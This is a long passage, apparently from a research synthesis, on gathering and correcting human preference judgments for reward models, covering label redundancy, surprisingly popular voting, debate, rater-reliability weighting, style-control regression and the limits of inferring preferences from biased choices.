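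Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a related result about tests that compare two classifiers. A developer with a large budget can best identify the more accurate classifier by labelling more items once each rather than taking majority votes on fewer items. For example, taking three votes per item increases the labels' average margin in favour of the better classifier by a factor of at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items once each improves the precision of the comparison by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

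The theorem assumes that labels are right more often than not. It can fail when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt call this situation unusual, but it may be common in preference data. If raters prefer longer responses and one reward model also scores them higher, the raters' labels will favour that model under either plan.

The evidence on training is mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study in which repeated labels worked better for some decision-tree models when labels were very noisy, and a 2021 study that found the opposite for language models with realistic noise. More pairs can also add little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no performance gain from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its starting set.

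Extra judgments of the same item lose value quickly, at least for emotion labels. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured how well other people's labels for a line of dialogue predicted one more person's label. In three datasets, the second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

A developer who collects nine votes should keep them all rather than only the majority label. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that, when the statistical model is correct, estimates from majority labels are less precise than estimates from individual votes, and their variance relative to those estimates grows with the square root of the number of votes. Dorner and Hardt add that majority labels can be safer when the model is wrong.

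Tests of whether one AI system is better than another may need more raters than developers expect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' habits, which carry over from item to item. On DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure of error.

A mixed plan fits these results better than either extreme. The developer might spend 7,000 judgments on pairs judged once, 900 on a test set of 100 pairs with nine raters each, 600 on repeats, and 500 on pairs in which length varies independently of quality. These proportions are a guess, but each part provides information that the others can't.

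Some developers instead add raters only where the existing ones disagree, as Tamber and colleagues did when there was no clear majority. This saves money but misses unanimous mistakes. If two raters are each independently wrong 30% of the time, they make the same mistake on 9% of pairs, and none of those pairs gets another rater. Collecting extra judgments on a random sample of unanimous pairs would show how common such mistakes are.

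### The surprisingly popular answer

When several raters judge each pair, a developer can also ask them to predict how others will answer, which sometimes makes it possible to identify the correct answer even when only a minority chose it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes this method, which selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

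Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but most people say yes because they know it is a large city in that state. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the true answer is no, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know these percentages but not which answer is true, and at first they consider both equally likely.

Someone who leans toward "yes" thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say "yes". Someone who leans toward "no" puts that chance at 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular. "No" is also correct, although a majority vote would have chosen "yes".

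The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that many others don't. Similarly, a rater who discovers that a citation is invented can report that the response is less accurate and also predict that most raters will prefer it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with a reduction of 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, people usually predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little room to depart from the majority's answer. That study was also the only one to recruit from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks like those that many raters do.

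The art results show how the rule corrects a shared bias. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high verdict from 50% to about 25%.

The rule can also help small panels. In the Philadelphia example, nine people who made ideal predictions would reach the correct answer 77% of the time with the rule and 27% by majority vote. Real raters will predict less well. If they all guess an even split, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

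The rule needs at least some people to have the missing information, so it can't find a flaw that nobody noticed. It also needs the question to have a correct answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the rule as a way to infer which of two possible worlds is the real one, because people would vote differently in each. If 60% of raters prefer a brief answer but they had expected 70% to do so, the rule would select the long answer, even though raters had only overestimated how popular brevity was.

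Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule even for questions that nobody can verify, such as artistic merit. That makes sense if experts can perceive merit that others miss. For preference datasets, the rule fits "Which response has fewer false claims?" much better than "Which do you like more?" *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to ranking several options, but also assumes that a true ranking exists.

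### Judging alone or after a discussion

Errors are most likely to cancel when raters judge independently, but then a rater who spots an invented citation can't tell the others. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that averaging the answers of a few small discussion groups was more accurate than averaging a large crowd's independent estimates. Its questions had numerical answers, such as the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup.

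Twenty groups of five give only twenty answers from a hundred people. If discussion merely averaged the views within each group, the average of the twenty answers would be as accurate as averaging all hundred views directly. To do better, discussion has to remove error that averaging leaves, perhaps because somebody explains a good method. Keeping the groups apart also stops one persuasive mistake from reaching everyone.

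In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how debate affects people's choices between a true and a false statement. The statements concerned ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides, and chose again.

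Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, left accuracy at about 50%. In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

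The researchers also pooled the same people's answers without discussion. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. These are the best results in the study, but the individual judges were already right 61.3% of the time after reading the debates, so most of the improvement came from the arguments rather than the voting.

Carro and colleagues found clearer harm from discussion among AI judges. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up correct answers less often (18.7%) than wrong ones (25.8%). People may behave differently, but the result suggests another benefit of recruiting raters who make different errors.

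These findings favour collecting preference judgments independently first, then showing raters the evidence that others found, such as a page contradicting a claim, and letting them revise. Raters don't need to see each other's verdicts. The developer should keep both the first and revised judgments, because agreement after an exchange is weaker evidence than agreement before it. On matters of taste, raters may have no evidence to share, and discussion could spread the most confident person's preference.

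### Costs and missing tests

Randomising costs almost nothing, and the main expense is raters' time. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and each text comparison took 79 seconds on average, so 9,000 comparisons would cost about $2,400 in wages. The 18 extra seconds per comparison that Shi and colleagues measured would add 45 hours of work, or $540. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that comparisons cost $0.10 to $0.70 each and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Experts and careful fact-checking would cost far more. A developer who can't afford them for every pair could reserve them for the test set, because a hidden flaw there would distort every later measurement.

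Other steps add administrative work. Using several vendors requires several contracts, and repeating pairs requires raters to come back days later. Recording how long each rater spends on a screen can reveal rushed work, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter warn that it raises privacy concerns. They report that survey respondents slowed down when the software told them they were going too fast, and that these warnings didn't make them quit early.

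The evidence for this plan is uneven. Random order cancels position effects as a matter of arithmetic, and studies of AI responses have used repeats and constructed pairs to measure raters' errors. Rotating frames, recruiting raters for their uncorrelated errors and asking for the surprisingly popular answer appear untested as ways to improve a preference dataset. The debate experiments used statements with known answers rather than pairs of chatbot responses.

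Nobody seems to have tested the steps together either. A direct test would randomly assign raters to this plan or to ordinary collection, give both groups the same total pay, and train a reward model on each group's judgments. The developer could then compare the two models on responses that contain planted errors and vary independently in length and tone. Agreement among raters would be a poor measure of success, because several of these steps are likely to lower it.

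## Correcting errors after the data are collected

A developer who inherits a preference dataset can't randomise the order in which raters saw the responses, but can still change how much each judgment counts, subtract the estimated effect of a feature such as length, or add new training examples. Each of these corrections requires an assumption about which part of the raters' choices is error.

### Weighting raters by reliability

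In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's reliability without an answer key, using only a record of who gave which answer. The method starts from the majority answers, estimates how often each rater departs from them, and recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. In the simplest version, a rater with estimated accuracy *a* gets a weight of log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0 for someone who guesses.

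Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds the same idea to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater chooses A) = a × P(A beats B) + (1 − a) × P(B beats A)

The probabilities on the right come from the Bradley–Terry formula. With a quality gap of 1, a rater whose a is 0.9 chooses the better response 68% of the time. A rater whose a is 0.5 chooses it half the time regardless of the gap, so that rater's choices have no effect on the scores. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a Bayesian version of this kind of model, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* tests several models that give more influence to raters with a high multiplier m.

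These methods work well against careless raters, whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's. They assume that raters agree because they are right, and a shared bias breaks that assumption. Suppose five raters judge many pairs, and the longer response is the better one in 60% of them. Four raters independently pick the longer response 90% of the time, whether or not it is better. The fifth picks the better response 90% of the time. With enough pairs, the simple Dawid–Skene method gets their accuracies exactly backwards:

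| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who favour length | 58% | 90% |
| The one who judges quality | 90% | 58% |

The method finds the set of answers that best explains the pattern of agreement, which here is the longer response in every pair. It gives the fifth rater's vote about a seventh of the weight of anyone else's. The final labels are right on 61% of pairs, although the fifth rater alone would have been right on 90%. If the longer response were better in only 40% of pairs, the fifth rater's estimated accuracy would fall to 42%, and the method would count the best rater's vote as evidence for the other response. Dropping raters who seem inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues tried with harm ratings, carries a similar risk.

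Crowd-BT also wastes information from raters with a position bias. A rater who usually picks the left-hand response agrees with the fitted scores about half the time, so Crowd-BT treats their choices as guesses. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose a model in which each rater sometimes judges on the merits and otherwise reacts to listed irrelevant features, such as position or background design. They tested it on 13,856 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. When they added simulated raters who always chose the first passage, up to the number of real raters, only their model's accuracy held steady.

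Their tests on search results were less clear. When they mixed simulated raters who always chose the option on the left with others who always chose the search engine Yandex, Crowd-BT looked more stable than their own model. Yandex had the better results in that test, so half of the planted errors pointed to the right answer, which may partly explain why Crowd-BT looked more stable. Their model also needs someone to list the irrelevant features beforehand, which is easy for position but harder for anything in the text.

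### Subtracting the effect of length and style

Public rankings of chatbots use regression to correct for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method for Arena, which the LMSYS research group started. Each chatbot gets one strength score, and the length difference gets its own coefficient:

log-odds of choosing A = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + βx

Here x is the difference between the two responses' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Dividing by the sum makes 520 tokens against 500 a small difference and 40 against 20 a large one. The regression also includes the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It can separate the effect of length from the chatbots' strength because the length difference between the same two chatbots varies from prompt to prompt.

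The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling makes one unit equal to a standard deviation, a response that much longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of the time. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

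The small coefficient for lists is surprising, because people in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the version with a list about 90% of the time. Longer responses tend to contain more lists, and when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. The studies also measured different effects, since LMSYS estimated the effect of a few more list elements across all kinds of votes, while Bharadwaj and colleagues added a list to a response and kept its content nearly the same.

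The correction assumes that the quality of a response doesn't vary with its length. Suppose voters don't care about length, but every extra 100 words usually brings content worth 0.3 in log-odds. A chatbot that writes 200 words more than its rival should lead by 0.6 and win 65% of the time. The regression would attribute the whole lead to length and rank the two equally. Voters who just liked long answers would produce the same data. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

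Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) contains a likely case of this overcorrection. Its ranking comes from people comparing two responses during their own conversations. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. People also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, so Scale AI tried correcting for loading time. With that correction alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from 2nd place to 7th. But the reasoning that causes the delay also improved results on difficult prompts, Scale AI found, so the correction probably removed some of the effect of quality.

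Tone raises a similar difficulty. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative ones also do so 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. If so, correcting for tone would lower a chatbot's score for doing what the user wanted.

The method is harder to apply to a reward model because the model reads the whole response. Even if a developer includes a length term during training and leaves it out when scoring new responses, the model's score can still depend on length. The developer therefore needs a further constraint, such as a penalty on any correlation between score and length. A ranking avoids this problem because each chatbot has only one score, which doesn't vary from response to response.

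### Adding counterfactual examples

A developer can also add training pairs in which a feature loses, instead of subtracting the feature's effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the response that raters had rejected, and recorded the original winner as better than this new version. They needed no new human judgments, because the response had already lost without the feature. They mixed in ordinary examples from Arena to keep the data from becoming too artificial, then trained the reward models further on the combined data.

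They then compared the reward models with the human majorities from their earlier experiment again:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The average difference between how often models and people preferred the feature fell further, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. A reward model can therefore favour jargon about as often as people do, but still favour it in pairs where people don't.

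The reward models' match with human preferences got worse for lists and agreement because the method can only train a model to score a feature lower. The models already favored lists about as much as people did, and agreement slightly less, so further training moved them away from human preferences. A developer who wanted a feature to have no effect could add it to chosen responses as often as to rejected ones. With either method, someone has to decide beforehand what effect the feature should have.

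The choice of target also limits what the results show. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a correction as successful if it brought the reward model closer to people's choices. That is the right test for a bias the model has exaggerated, as it had with length, but it can't detect a bias that people share with the model, so their strong preference for lists counts as correct.

### Adjusting the weight of each judgment

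Reliability models give each rater one weight, but a good rater can still fall for a particular trick. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every judgment its own multiplier m in the Bradley–Terry formula. An AI judge reads the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

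m = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ (theta) is a threshold and k controls how sharply m falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so m is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. In practice the formula works almost like a switch that removes suspect judgments.

Horter and colleagues tested it on questions designed to provoke known biases, such as anchoring and the conjunction error. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated human raters by labelling the biased answer as better in three of every four pairs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a small language model. The table shows how often the language model then gave correct answers in the larger test. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

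| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, same m for all | Correct answers, adjusted m | Judge accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% | 83% |

After training without the adjustment on labels that were right a quarter of the time, a language model was almost never right. Training with the adjustment improved the model even when five labels in six were wrong.

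The last column gives a rough estimate of how accurate the AI judge has to be. If m either keeps or drops each label, and the judge is right with probability a, then a share 1 − a of the biased labels and a share a of the correct ones remain. With three biased labels for each correct one, the remaining correct labels outnumber the biased ones only if a > 3(1 − a), or a > 75%. The results fit this fairly well. Every type of bias that showed almost no improvement had a judge accuracy below 80%, while all 21 types above 85% improved by more than 80 points. Horter and colleagues also argue that the method tolerates a judge with an accuracy as low as 57%, but they only recalculated the multipliers at that level and didn't train a model on them.

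The judge also has to assess the rater's choice, not just the question. In a smaller experiment on 205 questions, multipliers based only on how likely a question was to provoke bias left accuracy at 9.4%, about the same as no adjustment. Multipliers based on the choice raised it to 54.6%. Lowering the weight of a whole question shrinks the right and wrong votes by the same factor, so the wrong votes still outweigh the right ones.

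The experiments depended on known answers, which the researchers used to set θ and k and to reverse the judge's verdict for types of bias where it tended to be wrong. Most preference data have no such answers. If a rater chose a comforting response over a blunt one, the judge would have to decide whether the rater was swayed by flattery or wanted comfort, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

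### The identification problem

Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. The log-odds are 0.4. At least three kinds of rater would produce this figure:

| Rater | What agreement is worth to the rater | How far agreement misleads the rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values agreement | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Is indifferent to it but misled by it | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
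| Dislikes it but is easily misled | −1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A reward model that matched what these raters want would add 0.4 for agreement in the first case, add nothing in the second, and subtract 1 in the third. Collecting more choices would make the estimate of the total more precise, but we still couldn't tell how much each part contributes to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits that behaviour as long as the planner is free to vary. This is because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed actions anyway.

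Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that it doesn't help. One of the simplest explanations is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did. Another is that the person wants the reverse and always does the worst thing for their own aims. A realistic account of someone's values and biases has to specify, for instance, how strongly anchors affect that person, so it is probably longer than either. (The argument for this last step is informal.)

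They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them, so correction is still possible. But every correction relies on assumptions of this kind, whether or not the developer has stated them. For example, Dawid and Skene's method assumes that the majority tends to be right, and the style correction assumes that length has no value of its own.

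### What breaks the tie

Verified answers help when the question is about facts. If raters were asked which response is more accurate, a developer could estimate how much agreement misleads them by using a few hundred pairs in which a fact-checker has shown the agreeing response to be false. The developer could also tell that the fifth rater in the earlier example was the accurate one. Verified answers help much less when the question is "Which do you prefer?", because a person can prefer a comforting answer while knowing it is false.

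Randomised presentation works when everyone accepts that the thing being varied, such as position, shouldn't matter. Users might reasonably want agreement, so randomising the opinion stated in a prompt gives only the total of 0.4, not how much of it is error.

Raters' judgments after reflection can serve as the standard for correcting their first ones. Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing response, but only 45% still do after reading the evidence against it. The log-odds fall from 0.4 to −0.2, so by the raters' own later view, agreement had inflated the log-odds by about 0.6. This assumes that the later view is better. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values also shift, sometimes with something as minor as question order. Raters may also revise an answer because they think the developer expects it.

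All three methods are too expensive to use on a whole dataset, so a developer would normally measure a bias on a small sample and apply the correction to the rest, where the bias may be different. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped applying its style correction by default to chatbots that search the web, because style affected votes on them differently from votes on ordinary chat. In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the preference for agreement also varied widely with the kind of claim.

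### Why order is easier to correct than agreement

When software randomizes the order of the responses and records it, order is unrelated to quality, and the order term described earlier removes its effect. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new format, in which ordinary conversations sometimes turn into comparisons. It found that these votes favoured the response on the left and corrected for this by adding a term to its model.

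Agreement is harder to correct for. A person or an AI has to detect it, and will sometimes be wrong. It comes with other qualities that may deserve credit, such as warmth. Agreeing is also often right, so a correction has to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose does this. Moral and personal questions may have no verified answer to base this distinction on.

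Arena's second correction to the same votes falls between these cases. Voters favoured chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to remove that advantage. The term is as easy to calculate as the one for position, because Arena knows which company made each model. But a response that continues smoothly from what came before may be better for the user, and Arena can't tell from the votes how much of the advantage came from that.
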